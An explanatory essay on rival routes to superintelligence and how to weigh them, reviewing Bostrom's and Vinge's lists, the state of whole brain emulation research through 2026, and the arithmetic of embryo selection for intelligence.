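# Rival routes to advanced AI, and how to assign credence among them

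## How advanced AI might be made and how it might be organised

Several different technologies could lead to minds that far exceed any human mind today. Engineers could keep enlarging the machine-learning systems that AI companies already sell. Neuroscientists could scan a human brain and run a copy as software. Geneticists could raise the intelligence of future children, and surgeons could connect brains to computers. Each of these is a route, meaning a way of producing greater-than-human intelligence.

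The routes require different discoveries and would give different advance warning, so anyone planning for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) needs some view of how likely each one is. These views differ widely, partly because the evidence is thin and partly because people assign probabilities to different claims without noticing. Spelling out the claims resolves some of the disagreement.

### Terms

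In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that performs far better than humans "in virtually all domains of interest", as quoted in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online study guide to the book. A chess program does not qualify, however strong it is, because it excels in only one domain. The definition does not mention machines, so a group of people or a genetically altered brain could in principle qualify.

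Holden Karnofsky introduced the term "transformative AI" in 2016, for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, to define AI by its effects. *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence* applies it to AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. Karnofsky meant the term to be more inclusive than "superintelligence". A large collection of narrow programs that took over most office work and much of engineering might transform the world even if none of them was superintelligent. A generation of genetically enhanced scientists might change the world just as much, but they would not be AI.

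The comparison with the industrial revolution is vivid but imprecise. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) examines Karnofsky's examples, such as systems that outperform people in a wide array of jobs, and finds it far from obvious when such advances would amount to change on that scale. In *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser (2019) reported that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it. Two forecasters who both say "30% by 2040" may therefore be predicting different events.

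That 30% is a credence, i.e. a degree of belief expressed as a probability. Open Philanthropy's *Glossary of terms* explains how to test such numbers: a person is well-calibrated if the predictions they make with 30% confidence come true about 30% of the time. This test needs many predictions, and superintelligence arrives for the first time at most once, so nobody can directly check a credence about it. One can still look at the forecaster's record on other questions and at whether their credences are consistent with each other.

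### Bostrom's five routes and their forerunners

The list of routes that most later writers start from is in the second chapter of Bostrom's book. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* and its sequel, *SRG 4*, summarise the chapter. The five are:

- Artificial intelligence: programmers build intelligent algorithms, which may learn from data, borrow principles from the brain or imitate evolution.
- Whole brain emulation: researchers scan a brain in great detail, turn the scans into a model and run the model on a computer, which gives an "em", software that behaves as the brain would.
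- Biological cognition: people become more intelligent through genetic selection or other biological means.
- Brain-computer interfaces: devices that read signals from a brain or write signals to it give a person abilities such as perfect recall or fast arithmetic.
- Networks and organisations: a large system of connected people, or of other intellects, becomes superintelligent as a whole through better communication, better incentives and better ways to pool information.

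Machine learning at larger scale, the approach behind the leading systems of 2026, falls under artificial intelligence in Bostrom's list of routes. Bostrom listed routes without necessarily endorsing them. For example, he included brain-computer interfaces but argued that they were unlikely to produce superintelligence.

Bostrom did not always use the same five routes. In an article for The Conversation, written after the book came out, he split AI into "neuromorphic" AI with elements copied from biology, a mathematical approach from first principles, and brute computational force. He kept emulation and biological enhancement, and did not mention brain-computer interfaces. Progress on one route can also help another. Bostrom expected work on emulation to contribute to neuromorphic AI before it produced even a crude copy of a human mind, because programmers could borrow ideas from brain scans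 that were only partly understood. *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom’s Superintelligence*, a set of diagrams of the book, has arrows from biological enhancement and from networks and organisations to both AI and emulation, because smarter or better-organised people would do that research faster.

The older literature began with a single route. The statistician Irving John Good (1962) imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He supposed that engineers could then reach the level of a baby at many times the expense, and that of "the baby Newton" for a small further percentage. They would educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) turned this into an argument. It defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual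 activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

Good thought that the first such machine would come from a better understanding of the human brain, or of human thought, or both, and much of his paper presents a theory of how the brain stores meaning and memories. In Bostrom's terms, that is artificial intelligence that borrows heavily from biology. Later writers mostly took up Good's feedback loop, which does not obviously need a machine. The discussion under *SRG 4* includes a version of Good's passage that replaces "machine" with "person", so that people who far surpass everyone else could also improve people. One commenter replied that even someone far cleverer than the mathematician John von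 Neumann would lack the time to become an expert in every field, so such a person might never meet Good's definition.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the first real list of routes at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. His paper, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), named four ways science might create greater-than-human intelligence. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent; large computer networks, together with their users, might wake up as a single entity; interfaces with computers might become so intimate that their users count as superhuman; and biologists might improve the natural human intellect. The list contains recognisable versions of all of Bostrom's five routes except emulation, though Bostrom's networks are broader than Vinge's because they include ordinary institutions as well as computers.

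Vinge also divided his means into AI proper and what he called intelligence amplification, in which people remain part of the system. For amplification, he proposed chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers, and experiments that would give developing animal brains access to simulated neural structures. He thought amplification was very likely the easier route, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind.

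### Producing the capability and organising it

A route is a way to produce the capability. The literature often conflates the route with the form the capability would take once it existed. One extreme is the unified agent, a single AI system that makes its own plans to pursue goals across many domains. The other is AI services, a collection of bounded systems that together cover the tasks a general agent could do. One system might translate, another write code, and another design proteins.

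Emulation shows why it matters to distinguish how an AI is made from how it is organised. Suppose researchers emulate one physicist. They could run a single copy at a thousand times human speed, creating one very fast agent. They could run a million copies at ordinary speed and hire them out to competing firms, creating a workforce. Or they could have the million copies work together on one project. The scanning, modelling and computers are much the same in all three cases. It is a mistake to give 40% to "ems" (emulations) and 60% to "a unified agent" as though these were rivals, because an em can be a unified agent.

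Bostrom treated how advanced AI might be made separately from how it might be organised. His third chapter, which *Superintelligence 5* summarises, is about forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and a quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice. According to the summary, the distinction between emulation and AI is a separate dimension from these forms. *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom’s Superintelligence* likewise shows the five routes in one diagram and the outcomes in another. One axis of the outcomes diagram runs from a "singleton", a world with one dominant power, to a "multipolar" world with many. Where the world ends up on that axis depends partly on how the systems are designed and partly on what people and the systems then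 do.

Whether advanced AI will be "one or many" is ambiguous, since it can refer to how a system is built or to how power is distributed. For example, several unified agents might compete in a multipolar world, or a single government might own all the AI services and face no rival.

The route to advanced AI still makes some forms of organisation more likely than others, but it doesn't determine which one results. Because software is easy to copy, digital minds could multiply in a way that enhanced humans, who would be separate people with separate lives, could not.

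Networks and organisations fit awkwardly on Bostrom's list, because the way of organising intellects is itself the route. The economist E. Glen Weyl of Microsoft Research takes this idea further. In a November 2025 talk, reported in the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), he argued that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in the form of religions, democracies, corporations and cultures, which can do things no person can do alone. One of his examples was the Japanese Kaizen system, in which factory workers became better at improving their own step of production when they received well-chosen information about the whole process.

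Weyl and Bostrom could agree on every fact here and still differ on whether the organisational route has succeeded, because they use different standards. Weyl's standard is what individuals can do, and organisations passed that long ago. The entry *Collective superintelligence*, which follows Bostrom's book, requires a system's performance to vastly outstrip "that of any current cognitive system" across many very general domains. No existing corporation can meet this standard, because it is itself a current cognitive system. Nor does a corporation necessarily react faster than an individual. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of a thief who takes chewing gum from a large shop. The company can stop the theft no faster than one employee can, because its cleverness went into procedures that it worked out over months or years.

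### What the probability is a probability of

Someone who asks how likely a route is may want to know whether any route will succeed by a certain date, which route will succeed first, or which route deserves support, and each question needs a different estimate.

The claim that some route succeeds by, say, 2060 is a disjunction, meaning it is true if at least one route succeeds by then, whether machine learning, emulation, enhancement or another. Bostrom and Vinge both took the number of routes as a reason for confidence in the claim.

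Leaving ties aside, only one route to advanced AI can come first, so the credences that each route will be first must add up to the credence that any succeeds at all. A route can therefore be likely to succeed without competition but unlikely to be first. To take made-up numbers, a person could consistently give emulation a 70% chance of working by 2100 if nothing overtook it, but only a 2% chance of being first, because they expect machine learning to succeed decades sooner.

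The choice of which route to support should depend on how likely extra effort on a route is to improve the outcome. That likelihood depends on what the effort would change and what counts as an improvement, so the most likely route may be a poor choice.

Bostrom and Vinge both treated the question of which path would come first separately from which would be better. Bostrom's article for The Conversation said that if scientific and technological progress continued, human-level machine intelligence was very likely, with superintelligence shortly after. It cited a survey of AI researchers that put even odds on human-level machine intelligence by 2050, but added that it could come much sooner or very much later. Bostrom wrote that we do not know which path will get there first. He thought the most attractive path might be to enhance human cognition first. This would make machines overtake people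 sooner, but more competent humans would be in charge of the transition. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and thought that the Internet, as a combined tool of humans and machines, might get there before anything else. He had hoped that amplification would also prove clearly safer than AI, but by the end of his paper he claimed only that it might give people more options.

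*Superintelligence Reading Group 3* reports that Bostrom and Müller asked several groups which research approaches might contribute the most to human-level machine intelligence. Nobody in the group of the 100 most cited AI authors chose whole brain emulation, while 46% of participants at conferences on artificial general intelligence did. Respondents could choose more than one approach, so the 46% is the share who saw promise in emulation, not a probability that emulation will work by some date or come first.

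Some forecasts about a route extrapolate a measured trend to the level needed to reach the goal, as Vinge did with the steady progress of computer hardware. Others depend on a breakthrough, a new idea without which more of the same effort would fall short. Bostrom wrote that emulation would need very sophisticated technologies but "no new deep theoretical breakthrough", whereas *SRG 4* reports that, as of 2014, he saw the path to AI as less clear and possibly discontinuous.

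Forecasts are also subject to model uncertainty, the possibility that the model behind them is wrong. Vinge reports that at a workshop in 1992, some participants put the largest computers within three orders of magnitude of the human brain's power, while others conjectured a gap of as much as ten. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, closing the larger gap would take about 35 years longer. If the hardware trend ends first, computers might never reach the brain's power.

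## Whole brain emulation

Whole brain emulation would copy an existing intelligence. An accurate software model of a brain would think and act as the original did, even if nobody could explain how. The route therefore seems to offer human-level intelligence without a theory of intelligence. Much of the disagreement about it is about how much theory the copying would need.

### Scanning, translating and simulating

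In 2007, specialists in neuroscience, microscopy and computing met in Oxford to discuss what emulation would take. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, turned the discussion into a roadmap with three steps:

- Scanning: technicians chemically preserve a brain, cut it into pieces and image each piece finely enough to show the synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another.
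- Translation: software turns the images into a connectome, a map of the neurons and their connections. It also identifies each type of cell and estimates its properties, such as how strongly a synapse acts on the next neuron.
- Simulation: a computer runs the resulting model, along with a simulated body and surroundings for the body to act in.

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguished emulation from simulation. A system in state x(t) receives inputs I. Its dynamics f carry it to the next state, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and a function g turns the state into behaviour, O(t) = g(x(t)). A computer model with dynamics F simulates the system if it produces the same behaviour, within a tolerance, from the same inputs and starting state. It emulates the system only if F also matches f, apart from a relabelling of the states. A chatbot that imitated someone's conversation perfectly would be at most a simulation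 of that person. Brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so no model could track a particular brain exactly for long. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested a softer standard, which requires the model's errors to be smaller than the brain's own noise.

They left open how much detail a model needs. The coarsest models treat whole brain regions as modules, and the finest would track single molecules. Emulation is feasible only if details stop mattering below some scale, a property called scale separation. Computers have this property, since one can reproduce a chip's logic without modelling its electric currents. In an informal poll, most workshop participants placed the brain's cut-off somewhere between a network of spiking neurons and a model that also tracks chemical concentrations in each part of a cell. They thought emulation at that level would require brain images with a resolution of about 5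 by 5 by 50 nanometres.

Bostrom's later view that emulation needs no deep theoretical breakthrough goes back to his roadmap with Sandberg. They argued that one can run a brain with a database of its parts and the "local update rules" that govern how each part changes from moment to moment, without knowing why a piece of cortex is organised as it is or how the parts produce intelligence. They concluded that extrapolations of current technology seemed able to achieve the goal.

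This is weaker than saying that no new theory is needed. They wrote that emulation "cannot be achieved without some functional understanding", because researchers need theories to tell which data matter. They listed two questions whose answers could make the project fail: whether scale separation occurs in brains, and how much of a neuron's function researchers can deduce from pictures of it.

The roadmap also defines levels of success. A functional emulation produces basic brain activity, such as the patterns of sleep or waking. A species-generic emulation shows the full range of human behaviour and can learn as humans do. An individual emulation keeps most of one person's memories and skills. A species-generic emulation would probably be enough for advanced AI, since its owners could train it for work.

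### Hanson's argument that ems could come first

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) argued that emulation might arrive before anyone designed a human-level AI. He supposed that designing intelligence from scratch is one of the hardest tasks people face. If so, computers would match the brain's processing power well before programmers could write a mind to run on them. Meanwhile, neuroscientists might learn to model small units of the brain, such as cells or synapses, without understanding its larger organisation.

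Hanson compared this with "porting" software. A programmer can move a program to a new kind of computer without knowing how it works, as long as they know the language it is written in. He argued that a good-enough model of each small unit must exist, because physics is local and brain states are stable against small disturbances, but granted that it might be hard to find. If no AI could replace human workers, he expected profit to drive the spread of "uploads" (his word for ems). An upload that could practise contract law, for example, would be very valuable, and its owners or the upload itself could make copies. Hanson later described the resulting society in his book *The Age of Em* (2016).

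The first premise of Hanson's conditional argument looks much weaker in 2026 than it did in 1994. Hanson contrasted copying a mind with designing one, but machine learning does neither. Engineers train a network on data until it performs well, without needing to understand how the trained network works. Machine learning therefore shares the main advantage Hanson claimed for uploads, and it doesn't need a brain scan. His order of events could still come about if machine learning stalled for decades short of human ability. Even then, neuroscientists would have to find those good-enough models of small brain units, and there is now some evidence from animals that they can.

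### What researchers have built so far

*State of Brain Emulation 2025*, by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, reviewed twenty years of progress in five species and estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. Schons, who led the project, then gave his own forecasts in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), an essay for general readers.

Both works list three requirements: recording the activity of living brains, mapping their wiring and building models from the two kinds of data. Recording gets more emphasis than it did in 2008, when the roadmap aimed to estimate a neuron's properties from images of dead tissue. By 2025, modellers relied heavily on recordings, because a wiring diagram does not show how readily a neuron fires or how fast it recovers. According to Schons, even one digital neuron with a few synapses has hundreds of such parameters, and researchers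 set many of them by adjusting the model until its output resembles that of real neurons.

The table combines figures from both works.

| Species | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Largest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | whole nervous system, in about ten individuals | whole nervous system; basic behaviours |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | one whole brain in progress | all neurons, in basic form |
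| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | a female brain and a male central nervous system | whole brain; parts of feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | about 70 million | one cubic millimetre of visual cortex | single brain regions |
| Human | about 86 billion | about one cubic millimetre of cortex | all neurons, with guessed wiring |

Recording brain activity lags behind mapping brain structure. Zanichelli and colleagues found no animal in which researchers had recorded at least 95% of the brain at the level of single neurons. In the worm, the best recordings last only minutes and cover about half the neurons when the animal is immobilised, and less than a third when it moves freely. Scientists published the worm's connectome, a complete map of its 300 neurons, in 1986, and critics often ask why no one has emulated the worm in the forty years since.

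Schons replies that worms are unusually hard to film. A crawling worm's head swings nearly twice its own width each second, and its body twists into shapes that current software cannot track. Some larger animals are easier. One collaboration recorded 70,000 neurons in a single zebrafish larva while it performed tasks, then imaged the same animal's brain to trace the wiring. His explanation is plausible, but it also implies that an emulation requires another kind of data in addition to a connectome.

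#### The fly model of 2024

The most informative test so far used the fruit fly. A team at the University of California, Berkeley, modeled all of the roughly 140,000 neurons in the fly's brain, using a wiring diagram, or connectome, that other scientists had spent years preparing. Each model neuron adds up its inputs while its voltage leaks away, and fires when the voltage reaches a threshold. The team gave every neuron the same threshold, time constant and delay (Mineault, 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*). They set the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i to w × A(i,j), where A(i,j) is the number of synapses in the connectome, negative if the connection inhibits, and w is a single constant for the entire brain, which the team found by trial and error.

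Despite this crude recipe, the model reproduced parts of feeding and grooming. When the researchers switched on the simulated neurons that taste sugar, activity spread through the network much as it does in real flies. But the model did not fly, court, sing or learn, and Schons notes that the team silenced most of the virtual brain so that it would not interfere with the feeding response.

The result partly supports Hanson's second premise, because wiring plus a simple model of each neuron predicted real activity. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* describes similar evidence from a simulation of the optic lobe, the part of the fly's brain that processes vision. The simulation accurately predicted which neurons in living flies respond to different images. Flies may be a favourable case, however. Mineault points out that their brains are highly stereotyped, so wiring drives much of what they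 do, whereas learning shapes much more of the activity in a mammal's cortex. Success in flies is therefore weaker evidence about humans than the shared basic biology of neurons might suggest.

#### Simulating 86 billion neurons

In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated all 86 billion neurons of a human brain on 14,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that also run most AI. According to Schons, the simulation covered about five minutes of brain time and ran at 1/120 of natural speed, which implies about ten hours of computing. The chips spent much of that time waiting for messages from one another.

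The simulation had as many neurons as a human brain, but not the same wiring. The team extrapolated the connections from an MRI scan of one author's brain, which is far too coarse to show individual cells, and guessed the rest. They also gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The simulation is evidence about what supercomputers can handle, but it provides almost no evidence about whether a faithful model of a brain would behave like a person, because nobody had the data to make it faithful.

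#### The "uploaded" flies of 2026

In March 2026, Eon Systems, a neurotechnology company, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. Its video showed a simulated fly brain controlling a simulated body. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, a critical essay, quotes the company's caveats. Eon called the vision in its model "somewhat decorative" because it did little to drive behaviour, and said that staff had chosen some of the links between brain and body by hand. The company also warned against treating the work as proof that structure alone could recover all of a fly's behaviour. The essay accepts the work as useful engineering but objects to the word "uploaded".

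Two weeks later, Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, answered with what she called a digital sphinx. According to The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models*, her team connected a network based on a worm's connectome to a simulated fly's body and trained it until it could move the body. A worm has no legs, so its wiring cannot contain the fly's way of walking, which must have come from the training. A video of a connectome steering a body therefore proves little unless we also know how much training went into the link between the two.

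The same problem came up on a larger scale in September. Hobbyists used the connectome of a male fly's central nervous system, from the Janelia research campus in the United States, to make flies play the video games Doom and Beat Saber, among other stunts. Mineault calls the connectome's release recent, though Zanichelli and colleagues had already counted a proofread male connectome the year before. The connectome includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so a modeller can connect the brain to a virtual body through the nerves that control movement.

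Mineault looked for the source code behind the demonstrations and concluded that most did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of the Beat Saber fly said it was overtrained on one song and failed on others, which means it made little use of what it saw. Some projects trained a flexible control program on top of the connectome, and others adjusted the connectome's connection strengths until the fly behaved as intended. Either kind of training might have worked about as well with different wiring.

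Mineault's deeper reason for denying that anyone has uploaded a fly is that the connectome leaves out too much. It gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not the exact strength or delay of a synapse, the current that passes through it, or the electrical properties of the cells. Modellers have to guess these, copy them from earlier research or fit them to data. By the roadmap's standard, no fly model of 2026 is a species-generic emulation, which would have to show the animal's full range of behaviour and its capacity to learn.

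### The rules by which synapses change

Learning is the hardest test of the claim that emulation needs only better technology. A scan captures the brain at one moment, so running the model forward also requires the rules for how the brain changes. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo posted online in 2026, sorts these changes by speed. Neurons respond to their inputs within milliseconds, through well-established physics. Synapses become temporarily stronger or weaker over fractions of a second or a few seconds. Lasting changes in strength, which underlie much of memory, take minutes to hours. Over days and weeks, neurons grow new synapses and lose old ones.

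Slower brain processes involve more molecular machinery, and scientists know less about them. Most existing brain models avoid this problem by keeping the long-term strengths of connections fixed. Such a model can react to events but cannot form new memories, and according to the memo, its behaviour would probably stay plausible for only seconds or minutes. This would rule out Hanson's scenario, in which uploads earn their living by learning new jobs alongside their co-workers.

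Scientists know so little about the slow rules partly because they can't watch them at work. Electron microscopes show individual synapses but only in dead tissue, so each sample yields a single snapshot. The same is true of expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue until ordinary light microscopes can resolve its synapses. Microscopes for living brains resolve about a micrometre and reach about a millimetre below the surface, according to the memo. Neurons grown in a dish allow repeated measurements, but they may not behave like neurons in a working brain. *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (2014) named tiny probes for gathering data inside living brains as one of the two most uncertain factors for the whole project.

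To get around this, the memo suggests growing very large numbers of neurons, stimulating each in a known way, preserving them at different times and measuring what had changed. With enough examples, researchers could infer the rule for how a given type of neuron changes from one state to the next. The estimated cost is about $100 million for a million measurements and $5 billion to $10 billion for a hundred million. Nobody knows which number of measurements is closer to what would be needed to infer the rules.

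The memo argues that small errors in an em's rules would matter a great deal. Benzodiazepines, which are sedatives, impair the formation of memories, and some antidepressants change how people process emotions, although these drugs alter only a small part of the brain's chemistry. By contrast, patients who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak. An em with slightly wrong rules might therefore resemble someone on long-term medication, with altered learning and personality.

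The comparison can also support the opposite conclusion, since people who take antidepressants hold jobs and learn new things. Errors of that size would spoil a copy of a particular person but might not ruin a generic worker. Larger errors could be far worse, because a simulated brain might drift into states no living brain can reach.

So the 2008 claim is only partly right. Nothing about synaptic change implies that emulation needs a theory of intelligence, and Sandberg and Bostrom always said that it would need a detailed understanding of the brain's smallest parts. But they also thought that extrapolating current technology could be enough, and no existing instrument measures the slow update rules even on a small scale that engineers could then enlarge. Someone has to invent a new way to measure these rules, or show that scientists can work them out from experiments in dishes and from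 dead tissue.

Neural recording also falls short. Researchers can now film about a million neurons some twenty times a second, which gives 20 million readings a second. Schons estimates that a whole human brain would require 17.2 trillion readings a second, 860,000 times as many. He doesn't expect anyone to record every neuron in a mammal's brain in the near term. He thinks modellers of large brains will have to infer neural activity from structure and molecules in dead tissue, an approach he calls speculative and surprisingly underexplored.

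### Forecasts

Schons expects an accurate emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's, within three to eight years. If that succeeds, he thinks a convincing mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a first human emulation by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic. The costs could easily be ten times higher, and the first human emulation could come 20 to 50 years later. He says the first emulations would be generic because researchers would have to combine data from many brains.

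Schons's optimistic budget for a human emulation should be treated with caution. Scaling up from the mouse, he estimates that a first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion, which exceeds that entire budget, even if software takes over nearly all the checking that people now do by hand. His forecast therefore assumes that mapping a neuron will keep getting cheaper, as it has since the 1980s.

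Another date, a median of 2064, sometimes circulates under the name of the 2008 roadmap. It actually comes from a later model by one of the roadmap's authors, Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*. The model generates 100,000 possible futures. In each one, it draws at random the level of detail that emulation needs, a computing budget of between $1 million and $1 billion, and a curve for the falling cost of computing. It also draws a date within the next thirty years when serious scanning research begins, and lengths of time for the scanning and the neuroscience to succeed. Emulation arrives when the last of three requirements is in place:

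T(emulation) = max(T(hardware), T(scanning), T(neuroscience)).

In 20% of the runs of Sandberg's model, computers never become powerful enough for emulation. Among the runs that succeed, half have emulation before 2064, the middle half fall between 2053 and 2080, and only 2.4% have it before 2040. The model's overall chance of emulation by 2064 is therefore about 40%. Sandberg did not estimate the probability that scanning or neuroscience would fail for good, and said that nobody could.

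The median depends heavily on how one extends the trend in computing costs. With a different set of historical data, it moves to 2059, and hardware never becomes adequate in 51% of the runs. Hanson, who had encouraged the project, objected to this version in *Computing cost floor soon*. He found it wildly implausible that the cost of computing would soon stop falling for good, and that the money available for emulation would never grow. Sandberg's later version includes a curve without a floor. With that curve, hardware eventually becomes adequate in every run, but the median comes about half a century later, in 2115, because the curve follows the slow long-run trend in computing and misses the faster gains after 2000.

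Sandberg described the inputs as his own guesses and advised readers to be very sceptical of the predictions. Work since 2014 gives another reason for scepticism. In his main version, hardware is the last requirement to arrive in 56% of the successful futures and neuroscience in 35%, but Schons says that processing speed is not what holds the field back. Even for the worm and the fly, which take little computing power to simulate, modellers lack the data to set their models' parameters.

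Forecasts like these may also omit requirements. Alstott (2014), in *Will We Hit a Wall?*, noted that emulation depends on a network of technologies and that most forecasts consider only a fraction of it. A slow technology that nobody listed could hold up all the others. Recordings from living brains look like an example, since Sandberg's three requirements do not include them separately. Such omissions mostly make forecasts too early, because emulation cannot arrive until every required technology has.

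### Whether emulation could arrive before AGI

Even Schons's optimistic date for emulation is about two decades away. The 2026 memo forecasts artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, within twenty years and probably within five to ten. It therefore concludes that emulation is unlikely to come first. That conclusion depends on a forecast about machine learning, which rests on different evidence from forecasts about emulation.

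The memo then considers how quickly emulation could follow if AGI arrived tomorrow. Very capable AI could trace neurons through the images and design better experiments, but it could not speed up the chemistry. Cultured neurons take one to three months to mature before researchers can use them to study the update rules. Researchers would then want to test the entire process on mice, because scanning destroys the brain and they could not go back to record a crucial molecule they had missed. Preparing the human tissue would take several more weeks before imaging could start.

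The memo's headline figure is a delay of at least about a year, but its detailed argument allows for roughly six months if everything works the first time and someone spends about $10 billion on equipment. Otherwise, the delay could easily exceed twelve months. The one-year figure is a rough judgement about how often things go wrong, not a physical minimum.

The author wrote the memo with the help of Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model, and says that the ideas are their own but that the model wrote most of the appendices. The figures therefore need checking, and some of them are wrong:

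- An appendix plans to cut the brain into blocks one millimetre wide and expand them, and gives the expanded blocks as about 16 centimetres wide. A millimetre enlarged sixteen times is 1.6 centimetres. The laboratory would have to hold about 26 litres of gel at a time, not the 25 to 30 cubic metres in the memo.
- The same appendix allows 6.5 hours to image each block. In the experiment it relies on, 6.5 hours was enough for only a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. With the much faster microscopes that the memo assumes, one block would take nearly five days.
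- The memo describes a scan of a whole mouse brain by twenty electron microscopes over four years as though it had happened. Schons gives nearly the same figures as a projection from a 2023 report by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, and nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain.
- The memo takes Schons to be forecasting an emulation with fixed synapses. His essay lists changes in the wiring among the things that any viable emulation must include.

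None of these mistakes overturns the main argument. Technicians would process thousands of blocks at once, so a few extra days for each would hardly change the total time, and the smaller volume of gel makes the work easier. The equipment is a bigger obstacle. The memo calls for about 16,000 microscopes to image a human brain in a year, and a three-month scan would take about 64,000. Manufacturers currently produce a few hundred comparable microscopes a year. The design also combines a sample preparation and a fast optical system that nobody has yet made work together at the necessary resolution.

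The weakest step is finding the update rules. The memo's schedule assumes that a few months of experiments or simulations would be enough, but its cost estimates span a factor of a hundred because nobody knows how many measurements are needed. If the rules depend on many interacting conditions, the delay after AGI could be much longer than a year. A very capable AI might also find a faster method that the memo overlooks. The memo considers this unlikely, since any method must extract petabytes of information from features about 15 nanometres across, spread through the whole brain, but it acknowledges that its search for alternatives was not thorough.

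The first ems would be expensive to run. The memo's central estimate is that each would need 20,000 high-end AI chips, at about $40,000 an hour. This assumes that engineers could delete many of the weakest synapses without harming the model, which nobody has tested. If they couldn't, each em would need closer to 40,000 chips, at $80,000 an hour. With current connections between chips, an em might run at up to about five times human speed. Running one a thousand times faster than a person, as thought experiments often imagine, would need a different kind of hardware. At these prices, an em could not compete with human workers, let alone with the AI systems forecast in the memo for that time.

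With enough funding, emulation could in principle arrive before AGI. According to the memo, annual spending on emulation is in the low tens of millions of dollars, and hundreds of billions, the scale of investment in AI, would bring it meaningfully closer, but spending that much before AGI is unlikely. A long global halt to AI development would also give emulation time, and some people would welcome that order because they think human-derived minds would be safer. Such a halt is also unlikely, according to the memo.

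## Biological enhancement of human intelligence

Biological enhancement would produce more intelligent people, mainly by influencing which genes a child starts life with. Parents can already buy the weakest version, embryo selection. Stronger versions might produce people far more intelligent than anyone alive, but they depend on advances in cell biology or DNA chemistry.

### Choosing among embryos

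During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), doctors fertilise several eggs in a laboratory and transfer one of the resulting embryos to the womb. Each embryo gets a different random half of each parent's genes, so the embryos differ in any trait that genes influence. A laboratory can take a few cells from each embryo, read its DNA and tell the parents which embryo has the highest predicted value for a trait.

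For intelligence, the prediction is a polygenic score. Thousands of genetic variants affect intelligence, almost all of them very slightly. Researchers estimate these effects with a genome-wide association study, which compares the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people with their results on cognitive tests. An embryo's score is S = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …, where each x is the number of copies of a variant that the embryo carries (0, 1 or 2) and β is the estimated effect of that variant. Many variants in the score don't cause differences in intelligence themselves but sit close to one that does, and people usually inherit the two together.

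On average, choosing the top-scoring embryo instead of a random one gives

expected gain = E(n) × σ × r.

E(n) is the expected maximum of n random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The spread σ is the standard deviation in IQ that the genetic differences among the embryos would produce, and r is the correlation between the predictor and those genetic differences.

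For ten embryos, E(n) is 1.54. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, set σ at 7.5 IQ points, which the blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) calls a conservative choice from a range of 7 to 11. This value follows if genes account for half the variance in IQ, which has a standard deviation of 15, and half of that genetic variance lies among siblings: 15 × √(½ × ½) = 7.5. Selecting with a perfect predictor would then gain 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points, which Shulman and Bostrom also got by simulating ten million couples. Selecting with a predictor that has a correlation of 0.3 would gain about 3.5 points.

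Each additional embryo adds less to the expected gain from selection. With a perfect predictor, choosing the best of a hundred embryos would add about 19 IQ points and the best of a thousand about 24, but a typical IVF cycle produces five.

Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening human embryos for polygenic traits has limited utility*, simulated embryo selection using real genomes. They paired the genomes of 919 young Greek men at random and generated simulated offspring. Their predictor explained 4.3% of the variance in the men's IQ. The best of ten simulated embryos came out about 3 IQ points above the average, and the best of five about 2.5.

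Their correlation compares the score with measured IQ, whereas the one above compares it with the genetic part of IQ. A score that explains 4.3% of the variance in measured IQ has a correlation of 0.21, and σ in the formula becomes 15/√2, or 10.6. The result is 1.54 × 10.6 × 0.21, or about 3.4 points, so the example with a correlation of 0.3 roughly describes the predictors of 2019.

An individual child could land far from the average. Karavani and colleagues calculated that even a prediction that used all the heritable variation in IQ would leave a 95% range of 13 to 19 points either side of the predicted score. They also found that, in families with about ten grown children each, the child with the highest genetic score for height was the tallest in only 25% of families, although the height predictor explained nearly six times as much variance as the IQ predictor.

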